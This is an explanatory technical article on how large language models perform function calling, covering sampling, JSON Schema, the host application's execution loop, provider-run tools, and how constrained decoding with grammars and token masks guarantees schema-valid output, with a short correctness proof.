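# Function calling in large language models: how output is held to a schema, and how that differs from running code

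## How models produce text and what a JSON Schema says

Function calling lets a large language model request an action from another program. A developer gives the model a list of functions, each with a name, a description and the arguments it takes. When a user's request fits one of these functions, the model can reply with a short structured text containing the function's name and a value for each argument. The host application, which sends requests to the model and receives its replies, reads this text and determines whether to run anything. As the programmer Simon Willison (2023) wrote on the day OpenAI launched the feature, "Your code executes the function".

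In OpenAI's launch announcement, *Function calling and other API updates* (2023), a request to email Anya about coffee becomes a call to an email function, with a recipient and a body. A question about the month's ten best customers becomes a call with a start date, an end date and a limit. Ordinary software receives both calls. It requires each field to have an exact name and a value of an exact type, and it usually stops with an error otherwise, even if the meaning is right and only the punctuation is wrong. Providers can now guarantee the form of a call, with some documented exceptions, because of the way a language model produces text.

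### Tokens and sampling

A language model handles text in tokens, units that are often a word or part of one and sometimes a single punctuation mark. Each model has a fixed list of them, its vocabulary, which typically runs to tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. Given the text so far, the neural network computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. If z_i is the score of token i, its probability is

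p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. T is the temperature, a setting outside the network. A low temperature piles the probability onto the few highest-scoring tokens; a high one spreads it out.

Separate serving software then picks one token according to the network's probabilities, a step called sampling. It appends the token to the text and feeds the longer text back to the network. This loop stops when the software picks a token that marks the end of the output, or when the output reaches a length limit.

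Suppose the output so far ends with `"unit": "`, and the network gives `celsius` a probability of 0.80, `fahrenheit` 0.15 and `C` 0.03, with the remaining 0.02 spread over the rest of the vocabulary. (Real vocabularies may split these words into pieces, but in this example each is one token.) Software that always picks the most likely token will write `celsius`, but software that picks at random in proportion to the probabilities will write `C` about 3% of the time. A weather program that accepts only the two full words will then fail, even though the most likely token was valid.

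Small risks like this add up over a long output. If each token in a 40-token call had an independent 0.2 percent chance of breaking the format, about 8 percent of calls would contain at least one break. This figure is only an illustration, since actual risks vary widely between tokens. But it shows how a model can get nearly every token right and still produce a fair number of unusable calls.

Some of the controls that providers have offered developers show the split between network and sampler. In November 2023 OpenAI introduced a `seed` setting that makes a model return the same output most of the time, which is possible because the randomness comes from the sampler's draw. OpenAI also promised to return the log probabilities of the most likely tokens, and it added the settings for this on December 15 of that year, according to its *Changelog*. Developers could then see other likely tokens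 as well as the one the sampler had picked.

Two other settings, `top_k` and `top_p`, come closer than temperature to what a format guarantee needs, because they remove candidate tokens after the network has finished its computation and before the software picks one. `top_k` keeps only the k most likely tokens, while `top_p` keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Both appear, along with temperature, in the *Release notes* of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Some recent Claude models, including Sonnet 5, return an error if a developer changes any of these settings from its default, but Anthropic's servers still have to pick each token.

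Software can enforce a format at this point. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) notes that by default a model can produce any token in its vocabulary at any step, including a curly brace where one would make the output invalid. Removing the brace from the candidates prevents the error without changing the network's weights, the numbers set during training.

### JSON, JSON Schema and a weather function

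Function calls are usually written in JSON (JavaScript Object Notation), a text format that programs use to exchange data. A JSON object is a pair of curly braces around a list of fields. Each field has a name in double quotation marks, a colon and a value, and commas separate the fields. A value can be a string of text, a number, true or false, null, a list in square brackets, or another object, so JSON can nest to any depth. A single stray comma after the last field makes the whole text invalid, and a standard parser will reject it.

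These rules cover punctuation and structure only. The object `{"weather": "yes please"}` is perfectly good JSON and of no use to a weather service. JSON Schema fills the gap. It is a standard language for stating which fields, types and values a JSON document may contain, and a schema is itself a JSON document. OpenAI adopted it in 2023 as the language in which developers describe their functions. One of the company's launch examples was a weather function with a location and a choice of two temperature units, and a function definition along those lines looks like this:

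```json
{
  "name": "get_weather",
  "description": "Get the current weather in a given place.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "location": { "type": "string" },
      "unit": { "type": "string", "enum": ["celsius", "fahrenheit"] }
    },
    "required": ["location", "unit"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

The name and description show the model what the function is for. The schema itself is under `parameters` (Anthropic calls this field `input_schema`) and uses five keywords.

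`type` specifies what kind of value is allowed. Here, the arguments as a whole must form an object, and each of the two fields must hold a string. The number `2` and the string `"2"` are different types. Anthropic's documentation gives the example of a booking system that needs a whole number of passengers, but a model might supply `"2"` or `"two"`.

`properties` lists the fields and gives a small schema for each. A listed field is still optional unless `required` also names it. The schema also allows fields that `properties` doesn't list, unless `additionalProperties` is set to `false`.

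`enum` restricts a value to a fixed set. It is the tightest of the five because it leaves `unit` with two possible values, while `location` can be any string.

Here are four candidate sets of arguments, with the result of checking each against the schema:

| Arguments | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `{"location": "Boston", "unit": "celsius"}` | passes | satisfies every rule |
| `{"location": "Boston"}` | fails | `required` includes `unit` |
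| `{"location": "Boston", "unit": "kelvin"}` | fails | `enum` does not include `kelvin` |
| `{"location": "Boston", "unit": "celsius", "days": 3}` | fails | `additionalProperties` is false |

All four are valid JSON. The schema would also accept `{"location": "Bostn", "unit": "celsius"}`, or a call that gave Boston when the user had asked about Austin. Arguments that satisfy every rule are called schema-valid, even if their content is wrong.

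### Asking, training and enforcing

A developer who wants output of this shape can ask for it in the prompt, use a model trained to produce it, or have the serving software enforce it during sampling.

The easiest way to get JSON is to paste the schema into the prompt and tell the model to return only JSON. The instruction changes the probabilities the network computes, making well-formed output more likely, but the model can still choose any token in its vocabulary. It may write a friendly sentence before the first brace, which would break a parser that expects only JSON. In notes on an OpenAI talk from 2024, Willison described a stage when developers ended up begging the model for "Just the JSON please!" Anthropic says that even with careful prompting, developers may get invalid syntax, missing fields and inconsistent types.

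The standard remedy is to check each reply and resend the request if the check fails. If every attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the application needs 1/p attempts on average, or 2.5 attempts at a success rate of 40 percent. Real failures are unlikely to be independent, because a model that fails on a schema once will probably fail on it again. Each retry also takes time and money.

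Training changes the network itself. OpenAI fine-tuned its June 2023 models (trained them further on a narrower task) to recognise when a request calls for a function and to write JSON that matches the function's signature. When it updated GPT-3.5 Turbo in November 2023, OpenAI reported a 38 percent gain on in-house tests of producing formats such as JSON, XML and YAML. On the company's tests with complex schemas, gpt-4-0613, the first GPT-4 version with function calling, scored below 40 percent, and training brought the August 2024 version of GPT-4o to 93 percent.

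That is a large improvement but still a poor basis for unattended software. An application making 10,000 calls a day with equally difficult schemas would have to handle about 700 bad calls. Trained behavior can also change between model versions. In July 2023, OpenAI acknowledged that a new model may do worse on some tasks while improving on most, and let developers stay on a fixed version.

Enforcing, also called constrained decoding, changes how tokens are sampled. At each step the serving software blocks every token that would break the schema, so in the earlier example `C` would not be a candidate for `unit`. With enforcement added, the same GPT-4o model scored 100 percent on OpenAI's tests, up from 93. People who run a model on their own machines control the sampling step and can use this method, but developers who reach a model over the internet generally have to wait for the provider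 to offer it. OpenAI credited open-source libraries, including Outlines and Guidance, as inspiration for its own system.

The other two routes remain useful alongside enforcement. Enforcement can restrict `unit` to two words, but the choice between them still depends on the network's probabilities, and so does the choice of city. This is a good reason to combine the methods, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did. OpenAI trained its model on complicated schemas and also constrained its output. When Anthropic introduced its version, the service automatically added a description of the expected format to the prompt, so the prompt requested the same format that the sampler enforced.

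JSON mode, a setting for replies outside function calling, is stricter than free text but looser than full schema enforcement. When OpenAI introduced it, the company promised syntactically valid JSON. JSON mode does not enforce a particular schema, so all three failing rows in the table above would satisfy it. Developers who used it no longer had to worry about stray commas, but they still had to check for missing fields and, as Willison noted, for invented parameters and wrong types. OpenAI's current guide recommends Structured Outputs, its name for schema enforcement, over JSON mode wherever a model supports it.

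Before OpenAI launched function calling on June 13, 2023, developers relied on prompts, open-source tools, code that extracted data from free text, and repeated requests. JSON mode followed at DevDay, the company's first developer conference, which OpenAI (2023) had scheduled for November 6 of that year. The OpenAI changelog lists the GPT-4 Turbo preview, part of the same announcement, under that date. OpenAI released Structured Outputs for both function calls and ordinary replies on August 6, 2024. Anthropic opened a public beta of structured outputs for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1 on November 14, 2025. According to the Anthropic release notes, the feature left beta on the company's own API on January 29, 2026, but remained in beta on the cloud services Amazon Bedrock and Microsoft Foundry. A February 4 update to Anthropic's *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025)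 announced general availability on Bedrock.

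## A weather request followed from definition to answer

Suppose a user types "What is the weather in Paris?" into an app that uses a language model. The model's weights can't contain today's temperature, and the model has no connection to a weather service, but the app can have one. With function calling, the app links the model to the service by sending the model two requests and running ordinary software between them. The messages below follow the format of OpenAI's guide to function calling, which uses the Paris question. Anthropic's messages differ mainly in their field names.

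### The definition becomes part of the prompt

The host application sends the user's question along with the definition of a weather function. This version of the function takes a single argument, the location:

```json
{
  "model": "gpt-6-astra",
  "input": "What is the weather in Paris?",
  "tools": [{
    "type": "function",
    "name": "get_weather",
    "description": "Get the current weather in a given place.",
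    "parameters": {
      "type": "object",
      "properties": { "location": { "type": "string" } },
      "required": ["location"],
      "additionalProperties": false
    }
  }]
}
```

The code that looks up the weather stays on the host, and nothing in this request describes how it works. The code might contact a forecasting service with the developer's password.

The provider has to turn the definition into text for the model. OpenAI inserts it into the system message, a block of instructions at the start of the model's input, in a syntax it trained the model on. The definitions therefore take up part of the context window (the amount of text the model can take in at once), and OpenAI bills for them as input tokens. For accuracy, it suggests offering fewer than 20 functions at the start of a turn.

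For its open-weight gpt-oss models, OpenAI has published the syntax, which it calls Harmony. Going by the example in the README that OpenAI wrote for its Harmony library, the Paris function would reach the model looking roughly like this:

```
// Get the current weather in a given place.
type get_weather = (_: {
  location: string,
}) => any;
```

The JSON Schema has become a declaration in the style of the programming language TypeScript. The `any` at the end is the type of the function's result, so the model's input doesn't specify what kind of value the function will return.

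Anthropic uses a different layout. The template in its *Define tools* begins with a statement that the model has tools for answering the user's question, followed by formatting instructions, the definitions in JSON Schema, and the developer's own system prompt. According to Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*, the fixed wording takes up 286 tokens on Claude Opus 5.5, not counting the definitions.

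### From generated text to a call

The serving software now samples tokens in the usual way. In Harmony, a call begins with a marker that opens the model's message, followed by the recipient, `functions.get_weather`. Another marker labels the body as JSON. The arguments follow, and a final marker ends the call. Armin Ronacher (2026), in *Better Models*, describes tool calling as "rather crude in-band signalling", meaning that the request for an action travels in the same stream of text as everything else the model writes.

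Generation stops at the end of the call. A parser, which is a program that searches the text for these markers, then builds an object for the host:

```json
{
  "type": "function_call",
  "call_id": "call_5d1e9a3c",
  "name": "get_weather",
  "arguments": "{\"location\":\"Paris\"}"
}
```

The arguments arrive as a string containing JSON, which is why it has backslashes, and the host has to decode it. The identifier lets the host match a result to the right call. The model does not have to write this identifier. For example, vllm-mlx's *vllm_mlx.tool_parsers.harmony_tool_parser*, an open-source parser for the gpt-oss models, generates one by appending eight random characters to `call_`.

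Different models need different parsers. *Tool Calling*, the documentation for the widely used open-source server vLLM, lists more than twenty. Some models write their calls in JSON and others in tags that resemble XML. A growing number write a Python-style list such as `[get_weather(city='Paris')]`, which looks like a line of a program, but the parser only reads the name and the arguments from it. vLLM also supplies a template for writing a parser for a new model. Until someone fills in the extraction code, the template returns the model's text to the host unchanged, with an empty list of calls.

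Because the model learns the format, how reliably it calls a tool depends heavily on training. Anthropic publishes definitions for a few common operations, such as running shell commands and editing files. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, Claude was trained on thousands of successful runs with these exact definitions and calls them more reliably than custom tools that do the same job.

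Ronacher may have run into the other side of this. The coding tool Pi has an edit function that takes a list of replacements, each with an old text and a new text. Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 sometimes added fields that don't exist, such as `requireUnique` or `matchCase`, and older Claude models did not. The replacement text was correct in every bad call Ronacher inspected. A fresh request to edit a file never triggered the fault, but when Ronacher continued one user's long session, Opus 4.8 failed about 20% of the time.

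Ronacher suspects that Anthropic trains its newer models in something like Claude Code, its own coding agent. Claude Code has a flatter edit function with one optional flag, and it silently drops fields it doesn't recognise, so a slightly malformed call would still finish the task and earn a reward in training. This is a guess about a closed system, but it would explain why the newer models do worse. Enforcing the schema during sampling eliminated the errors in Ronacher's tests.

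### The host runs the function

The host now receives the reply, but no weather lookup has run yet. On Anthropic's service, the reply's `stop_reason` field has the value `tool_use`, which means the model has requested a tool.

The name in the call is only a string, and the host's code determines what it refers to. OpenAI's sample code has one branch for `get_weather` and another for `send_email`, and any other name produces an error. If a developer connected `get_weather` to code that deletes a file, the same call from the model would delete the file.

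In our example the host has a working weather lookup. It runs the lookup for Paris and packs the outcome into a result with the same identifier:

```json
{
  "type": "function_call_output",
  "call_id": "call_5d1e9a3c",
  "output": "{\"temperature\": \"25\", \"unit\": \"C\"}"
}
```

The result can be JSON, an error code or a plain sentence, because the model receives it as text.

The host then sends a second request, which has to include the definition, the question and the call as well as the result, because the network retains nothing from the first request. The host can also refer to an earlier response that OpenAI has stored. The model uses this input to write the reply that the user sees: "The weather in Paris today is 25C."

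The model could also write another call, perhaps for tomorrow's forecast, and the host would repeat the same steps. Anthropic describes the host's side as a loop that continues while `stop_reason` is `tool_use`.

The lookup ran between two stretches of token generation, in a program the model has no access to. Anthropic says, "The model never runs anything on its own." Claude receives the developer's schema and the result the developer's code returned, but never the implementation.

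### What happens if the host behaves differently

A good way to test this claim is to change only the host's behavior. If the host writes the object containing `get_weather` and Paris to a log and does nothing more, no lookup happens and the user gets no answer.

If the host tries to continue the conversation without returning a result, Anthropic's service rejects the request with an error about the missing result, according to Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*. This rule only concerns the form of the conversation, so the host could satisfy it by returning "The user declined this request" without running the weather function.

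A host can also return a false temperature, much as Anthropic's sample code does for a San Francisco version of the question. The sample returns a fixed string, "15 degrees Celsius, partly cloudy", with a comment marking where a real application would contact a weather service. In the printed answer, the model reports 15 degrees and partly cloudy skies as the current weather in San Francisco. A model might question a result of 400 degrees, but it has no way to tell whether a plausible figure like 15 was measured or invented.

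The same applies to actions. OpenAI's sample email function is a stand-in that prints the recipient and the message and returns the status `sent`. The guide's sample answer to the user is then "I've sent that email to Bob," although Bob will not receive one. An application that needs to know whether an email went out should check its mail system, because the model's statement is based only on the string it received.

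In the last variation, the host declares a function that it never means to run. Willison had been doing this in a plugin called datasette-extract, as he mentioned in a post on the launch of Structured Outputs. He defined a function that he had "no intention of executing" because he wanted the arguments. Suppose a developer wants the sender's details from a long email. The developer declares a function called `save_contact` with fields for a name and an address, gives the model the email, and receives a call such as this:

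```json
{
  "type": "function_call",
  "call_id": "call_e20b7714",
  "name": "save_contact",
  "arguments": "{\"name\":\"Dana Ruiz\",\"email\":\"dana@example.org\"}"
}
```

The host copies the two values into a spreadsheet and stops. There may be no code anywhere named `save_contact`. The definition is in effect a blank form that the model has filled in.

Willison also quotes OpenAI's Ted Sanders on a more elaborate version of the trick. Developers who wanted a structured reply could define a dummy function that took, say, a two-page report to the user as one of its arguments, then return `{"success": true}` as if the function had run. Structured Outputs made this unnecessary by letting developers attach a schema to an ordinary reply.

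### Automatic execution

Often, no person checks a call before it runs. Anthropic's software library for developers includes a component that runs the whole loop. *Tool Runner (SDK)* describes how it runs tools when Claude calls them, returns the results and keeps track of the conversation. Developers who want a person to approve calls have to write the loop themselves.

OpenAI's short sample programs also run every call whose name they recognise. In software like this, only a few milliseconds may pass between a call and its execution, but a developer can add a check before the call runs.

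### Tools that the provider runs

Some tools seem to contradict the rule that the model only asks. Anthropic offers several that run on its own servers, including web search, web page retrieval and code execution. The developer switches the tool on, sends one request and may get back a finished answer with current information in it. If the Paris app used web search in place of its own function, the reply could include this block, which follows the format in Anthropic's *Server tools*:

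```json
{
  "type": "server_tool_use",
  "id": "srvtoolu_01A2B3C4D5E6F7G8H9",
  "name": "web_search",
  "input": { "query": "weather in Paris today" }
}
```

The search result follows in the same reply, and the developer writes no code to handle either block. The loop is still the one described above, with Anthropic's servers in place of the host. The model writes a query, separate software on the servers runs the search, and the servers add the results to the model's input so that it can continue. The model may then write more queries, all within the developer's single request.

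This internal loop is limited by default to 10 rounds per request. If the model is still searching at that point, the reply has the stop reason `pause_turn` and may end with a call that has not been run. To continue, the host sends the reply back unchanged, with the same tools. The work can pause again, so Anthropic advises developers to cap the number of continuations. If the tool was running code, the host must also send back the identifier of the container (the isolated environment that holds the files), or the files from earlier in the turn are lost.

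A model can issue calls to both kinds of executor at once. In one of Anthropic's examples, the model issues one call to fetch a web page, which Anthropic handles, and another to run a command on the developer's own machine. The service returns both calls with the stop reason `tool_use` before running either, and fetches the page only after the host supplies the command's result. The host can recognise the unfinished fetch only because it has no matching result.

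Where a tool runs also affects who can stop it. Developers can inspect a call to their own function before running it. With a server-run search, they normally see the query only after the search has run, so they have to set limits beforehand, such as a list of permitted websites or a maximum number of searches. A tool designed by a provider may still run in the developer's application. Anthropic defines its shell tool, for example, but the developer's application has to run the commands.

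### Choosing whether to call, and how often

So far the model has been free to answer directly or to call a function. The `tool_choice` setting changes this. OpenAI and Anthropic offer the same four basic options, with slightly different names:

| Effect | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| The model may call functions or answer directly | `auto` | `auto` |
| The model must call at least one function | `required` | `any` |
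| The model must call one particular function | forced function | `tool` |
| The model can't call a function | `none` | `none` |

OpenAI also lets developers restrict the model to part of the list without changing the definitions in the request, so they keep the discount for repeated prompt text.

The default is `auto` when a request includes functions. A forced call suits a program that needs arguments every time, such as the contact extractor, but it prevents the model from asking for details the user left out. Anthropic warns that Claude may guess New York if someone asks "What's the weather?" without naming a place. That can happen even under `auto`, which allows the model to ask which city the user meant.

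Anthropic's service forces a call by starting the model's reply itself, so that the model can only continue with a call. The model therefore gives no explanation before the call and skips any reasoning it might otherwise have done first. Several of the newest Claude models don't allow forced calls. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, both models accept only `auto` and `none` and return an error for the other two options.

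Anthropic suggests instead leaving the setting at `auto`, naming the tool in the instructions and turning on schema enforcement. The instructions make a call likely but don't guarantee one.

A model may also write several calls in one turn. If the user asks about Paris and Bogotá, the reply can contain two:

```json
[
  { "type": "function_call", "call_id": "call_91c04be7",
    "name": "get_weather", "arguments": "{\"location\":\"Paris\"}" },
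  { "type": "function_call", "call_id": "call_3fa8d260",
    "name": "get_weather", "arguments": "{\"location\":\"Bogotá\"}" }
]
```

Both calls have the same function name, so the host uses the identifiers to tell the two temperatures apart. It can run the lookups one after the other or at the same time. OpenAI recommends that host software always allow for several calls, though developers can set `parallel_tool_calls` to `false` to get at most one per turn.

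Calls in the same batch can't use each other's results, because the model writes all the calls before it receives any results. If the user wants a hotel in whichever city is warmer, the hotel search has to wait for the next round.

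## OpenAI's strict mode and the blocking of invalid tokens

A developer turns on schema enforcement in OpenAI's API by adding `"strict": true` to a function definition. OpenAI introduced this setting, called strict mode, in August 2024 and published a short account of how it works, with some test scores. The models in that account are long out of date, but it still describes the method clearly.

The scores of under 40%, 93% and 100% come from OpenAI's own test of "complex JSON schema following". The test measured only how often a model's output matched the schema, so an output with the right fields but wrong answers in them would pass. The rise from under 40% to 93% is the difference between gpt-4-0613 and gpt-4o-2024-08-06, which came out 14 months later and differs in much more than its training on schemas. The rise from 93% to 100% is the difference between the newer model without constrained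 decoding and the same model with it, so only those seven points can be credited to constrained decoding.

A perfect score is rare in tests of language models, but it is what this method should produce if the software works correctly.

### From schema to grammar

OpenAI's software first converts the schema into a context-free grammar. A grammar is a set of rules that defines which strings are permitted, and in a context-free grammar a rule can refer to itself. For the weather function with a location and a unit, the rules would look roughly like this:

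```
call   : '{' '"location":' STRING ',' '"unit":' UNIT '}'
UNIT   : '"celsius"' | '"fahrenheit"'
STRING : '"' CHARACTER* '"'
```

The text between single quotation marks has to appear exactly as written. The vertical bar separates alternatives, and the star means "any number of these, including none". (The sketch leaves out spaces and the rule for `CHARACTER`.)

Each keyword in the schema has become part of a rule. The `enum` is now the two alternatives in `UNIT`, and the string type is now `STRING`. Both fields appear in `call` with no option to skip them, which enforces `required`. No rule allows any other field, which enforces `additionalProperties: false`. Strict mode requires these last two settings for every object in the schema. If a developer leaves out `strict` in the Responses interface, OpenAI tries to adjust the schema to fit strict mode and falls back to unenforced calls if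 it can't. In the Chat Completions interface, enforcement stays off.

The grammar is stricter than the schema about field order. JSON Schema allows fields in any order, so an object with `unit` before `location` is valid. But according to OpenAI's *Structured Outputs*, fields always come out in the order in which the schema lists them. This keeps the grammar small, since ten fields could otherwise appear in 3,628,800 orders. It doesn't affect the application, because a JSON parser reads fields in any order.

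Next, the software converts the grammar into a form it can search quickly and stores the result. In 2024 this took under 10 seconds for a typical new schema and up to a minute for a complex one. Later requests with the same schema used the stored version and avoided this delay. By May 2025 OpenAI had switched to LLGuidance, an open-source engine that starts in about two milliseconds on average, according to the Guidance developers, whose library LLGuidance grew out of.

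### One step of masking

Once the grammar is ready, the software runs the ordinary sampling loop with a few extra lines:

```
text = ""
repeat:
    p = network(prompt + text)            # a probability for every token
    allowed = legal_next(grammar, text)   # the token mask
    set p[t] to 0 for every t not in allowed
    divide p by its sum
    t = sample(p)
    if t is the end marker: stop
    text = text + t
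```

The network does the same computation as before, without access to the mask. But its next input includes the token the sampler picked, so the mask indirectly affects later probabilities. Finding the allowed tokens is the difficult step, because the software has only milliseconds to go through the whole vocabulary.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, write the masking step as a formula. If P is the network's probability and P_C the probability after masking, then

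P_C(s_t | prefix) = P(s_t | prefix) · 1[s_t allowed] / Z_t

Here s_t is the token at step t, and the prefix is everything before it. The bracketed term equals 1 if the grammar allows the token and 0 if it doesn't. Z_t is the total probability the network gave to the allowed tokens, and dividing by it makes the remaining probabilities add to 1 again.

Suppose a user asks for the temperature in Boston in kelvin, and the model has written `{"location":"Boston","unit":"`. As before, each unit is a single token.

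| Next token | Network's probability | Allowed? | After masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| `kelvin` | 0.40 | no | 0 |
| `celsius` | 0.30 | yes | 0.75 |
| `fahrenheit` | 0.10 | yes | 0.25 |
| everything else | 0.20 | no | 0 |

The allowed tokens had a total probability of 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.40, which is Z_t. Dividing each token's probability by Z_t gives celsius 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75 and fahrenheit 0.10 / 0.40 = 0.25. Celsius remains three times as likely as fahrenheit, as it was before masking.

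But the output doesn't show that the most likely answer was removed. The host application receives `{"location":"Boston","unit":"celsius"}`, the same text it would receive if the network had given celsius a probability of 0.99. The low Z_t was a warning that 60% of the probability lay on blocked tokens, but a function call has no field for Z_t.

A developer who expects such requests can add a fallback value, such as `other` in the list of units. OpenAI's guide also allows a field to be `null`. The sampler chooses between `other` and `celsius` after the opening quotation mark, but `null` has no quotation marks, so the sampler has to choose it one step earlier, before the mask has blocked anything in favor of `celsius`. Either option helps only if the network gives it a reasonable probability.

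The mask also has to be applied before settings such as `top_k`. With `top_k` at 1, the sampler would keep only `kelvin`. A mask applied afterwards would block the only remaining token, so Z_t would be zero and the formula would be undefined.

### Masking compared with retrying

Masking does not give the same results as letting the model write freely and discarding every invalid reply, because masking checks one token at a time. Suppose another weather service accepts the units `deg_C` and `fahrenheit`. The model tends to write `degrees`, which this service rejects and which the model's vocabulary splits into `deg` and `rees`. At the first step, the model gives `deg` a probability of 0.90 and `fahrenheit` 0.10. After `deg`, it gives `rees` 0.99 and `_C` 0.01.

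Without masking, the model writes `degrees` about 89% of the time, `fahrenheit` 10% and `deg_C` 0.9%. An application that retries until it gets a valid unit therefore gets `fahrenheit` in about 92% of cases. With masking, `deg` is allowed at the first step because it could be the start of `deg_C`, so the sampler picks it 90% of the time. The mask then blocks `rees` and leaves only `_C`, so the application gets `deg_C` in 90% of cases.

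Nguyen and colleagues derive the general rule that masking divides a complete valid output's original probability by the product of all the Z_t along the way. For `deg_C` that product is 1 × 0.01, which turns 0.9% into 90%. An output's probability can rise greatly simply because the network assigned a very low probability to continuing that way. Whether this makes answers worse in practice is an empirical question on which researchers disagree.

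### Why the legal tokens keep changing

The software can't draw up one list of legal tokens for the whole reply. OpenAI's example is a schema for an object with a single field, `value`, which has to be a number:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": { "value": { "type": "number" } },
  "required": ["value"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

An output can begin with `{`, or with `{"` if the vocabulary has a token for those two characters together. Once the model has written `{"val`, an opening brace is no longer legal. Continuing the example to the end of the object gives masks like these:

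| Text so far | Some allowed tokens | Some blocked tokens |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | `{`, `{"` | `value`, `7`, end marker |
| `{"val` | `ue`, `ue"` | `{`, `}`, `id` |
| `{"value":` | `7`, `-` | `"`, `true`, `}` |
| `{"value":7` | `2`, `.`, `}` | `,`, `"`, end marker |
| `{"value":72}` | end marker | `,`, `{`, `7` |

The comma in the fourth row would be valid in most JSON objects. Here, the only things that could follow it are a second field, which the schema doesn't allow, or a closing brace, which can't come after a comma in JSON. The software therefore has to block the comma because there is no valid way to continue after it.

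The number of legal tokens also changes. In the middle of the weather function's `location` string, almost any token is legal, including a brace, which is ordinary text inside quotation marks, so the mask blocks very few tokens there.

Tokens also don't match the units of the grammar. *Machine-Checked Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (Bhat, Dandu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the JSON value `true`. One token may contain the whole word and another only `tru`. A token may also combine several punctuation marks, such as `}]`. The software therefore has to check that the grammar allows every character in a token at its position.

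### Why a finite-state machine is not enough

A simpler method uses a finite-state machine, which checks text using a fixed number of states. It starts in one state, and each character it reads moves it to the next. If no move exists for a character, the text is invalid. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the usual approach, in which software turns the schema into a regular expression (a pattern for strings), turns that into a finite-state machine, and works out a token mask for each state. During sampling, the software only has to look up the mask for the current state.

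This works for the `value` schema, and it would work for the weather function. OpenAI chose context-free grammars because of schemas that refer to themselves. Its example describes a user interface, where each element has a type (such as `div`, `button` or `form`), a label, some attributes and a list of children. The relevant part is short:

```json
"children": {
  "type": "array",
  "items": { "$ref": "#" }
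}
```

The `#` stands for the whole schema, so each child is a complete element that can have its own children. The schema sets no limit on the depth of nesting, and the elements in OpenAI's sample output, a web page for a gardening company, are nested five deep.

To finish such an output correctly, the model has to close exactly as many elements as it has opened. A machine with 1,000 states can't check this at every depth. One text for each number of open nested elements from 0 to 1,000 makes 1,001 texts, so at least two of them must leave the machine in the same state. If those two open 3 and 8 elements, for example, and both continue with the characters that close 3 elements, the machine must accept both or reject both. Accepting both lets through a text with five elements still open, and rejecting both rejects a valid one. A machine with more states can check deeper nesting, but it still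 fails at some depth.

A context-free grammar handles this case with a rule that refers to itself. Roughly, an element is some fixed text, then a list of elements, then some closing text. Software that follows such a grammar keeps a list called a stack, adding an entry whenever something opens and removing the latest entry whenever something closes. Bhat and colleagues use sums in parentheses as an example. A closing parenthesis is legal after `(1` but illegal after `1`, because the stack is empty after `1`.

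A finite-state machine can still cover nesting up to a chosen depth, with a separate copy of its states for each level. That would be enough for many functions, and OpenAI says the difference doesn't matter for very simple schemas. But it did affect which schemas the tools available in late 2024 could support. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) compared the features of software from that period and listed recursive schemas as supported by OpenAI but not by Outlines, which converted schemas to regular expressions.

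### A proof that completed outputs are valid

If every mask is correct, every completed output is valid under the schema. To prove this, let L be the set of complete texts that the grammar permits. A text is viable if it is in L or can be extended to a text in L. In the weather example, `{"location":"Bos` is viable and `{"city` is not.

A mask is correct if it meets two conditions at every viable text w:

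1. It allows a token v only if the longer text wv is also viable.
2. It allows the end marker only if w is already a member of L.

The proof is by induction on the number of tokens. The text starts empty, and the empty text is viable as long as L has at least one member, since that member is a continuation of it. Now suppose the text w after some number of steps is viable. Blocked tokens have probability zero, so the sampler must pick an allowed one. If it picks an ordinary token v, then wv is viable by condition 1, so the text stays viable at every step. If it picks the end marker, then w is a member of L by condition 2. The completed output is therefore schema-valid if every member of L satisfies the schema.

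The argument doesn't depend on the network's probabilities. Even a network with random weights would produce a valid call if it reached the closing brace, though it would fill `location` with nonsense. OpenAI's 100% figure is therefore mainly evidence that the masking software worked, while the 93% figure is evidence about the model itself.

Bhat and colleagues use a stronger definition of a correct mask: it allows a token exactly when that token can lead to a valid output, so it never blocks one that could. The proof of validity doesn't depend on this added condition, but without it the software could block the right answer for no reason or reach a point where it allows no token at all.

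### What the proof assumes

The grammar has to permit only texts that satisfy the schema, but the engines that convert schemas into grammars often get this wrong. Geng and colleagues ran four open-source engines through the official JSON Schema test suite, which has examples of valid and invalid documents for each feature. In the 43 categories left after they removed some tests, XGrammar, a widely used engine, allowed at least one invalid document in 38. Guidance did so in only one, but it rejected some of the schemas in 25 categories, while XGrammar did so in 3. An engine that doesn't support a rule can either reject the schema or ignore the rule, and ignoring it breaks the guarantee that the output will match the schema, without producing an error message.

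OpenAI took the cautious option of rejecting schemas it couldn't enforce. Geng and colleagues also tested strict mode on several collections of real schemas, requesting one output per schema and checking it with a standard validator. OpenAI accepted 89% of the schemas in their collection of function signatures, and every output for those complied. On the hardest collection from GitHub, it accepted only 9%, again with full compliance. The lowest compliance rate for accepted schemas in any collection was 92%. This outside test largely supports OpenAI's perfect score, but only for schemas that OpenAI accepts. The results predate the switch to LLGuidance, which increased the number of supported features.

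The code that computes the masks also has to be correct, which is hard to achieve. Bhat and colleagues found an error that breaks condition 2 in a published algorithm, GreatGramma, while writing a proof of its correctness and checking it with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. Take the pattern `(ab)*a`, which permits `a`, `aba`, `ababa` and so on. After reading `ab`, the algorithm's finite-state machine returned to its starting state. The published version allowed the end marker in that state so that an empty text could end there, which meant it also accepted `ab` as complete. Bhat and colleagues fixed this by adding a separate starting state that the machine never re-enters partway through a text.

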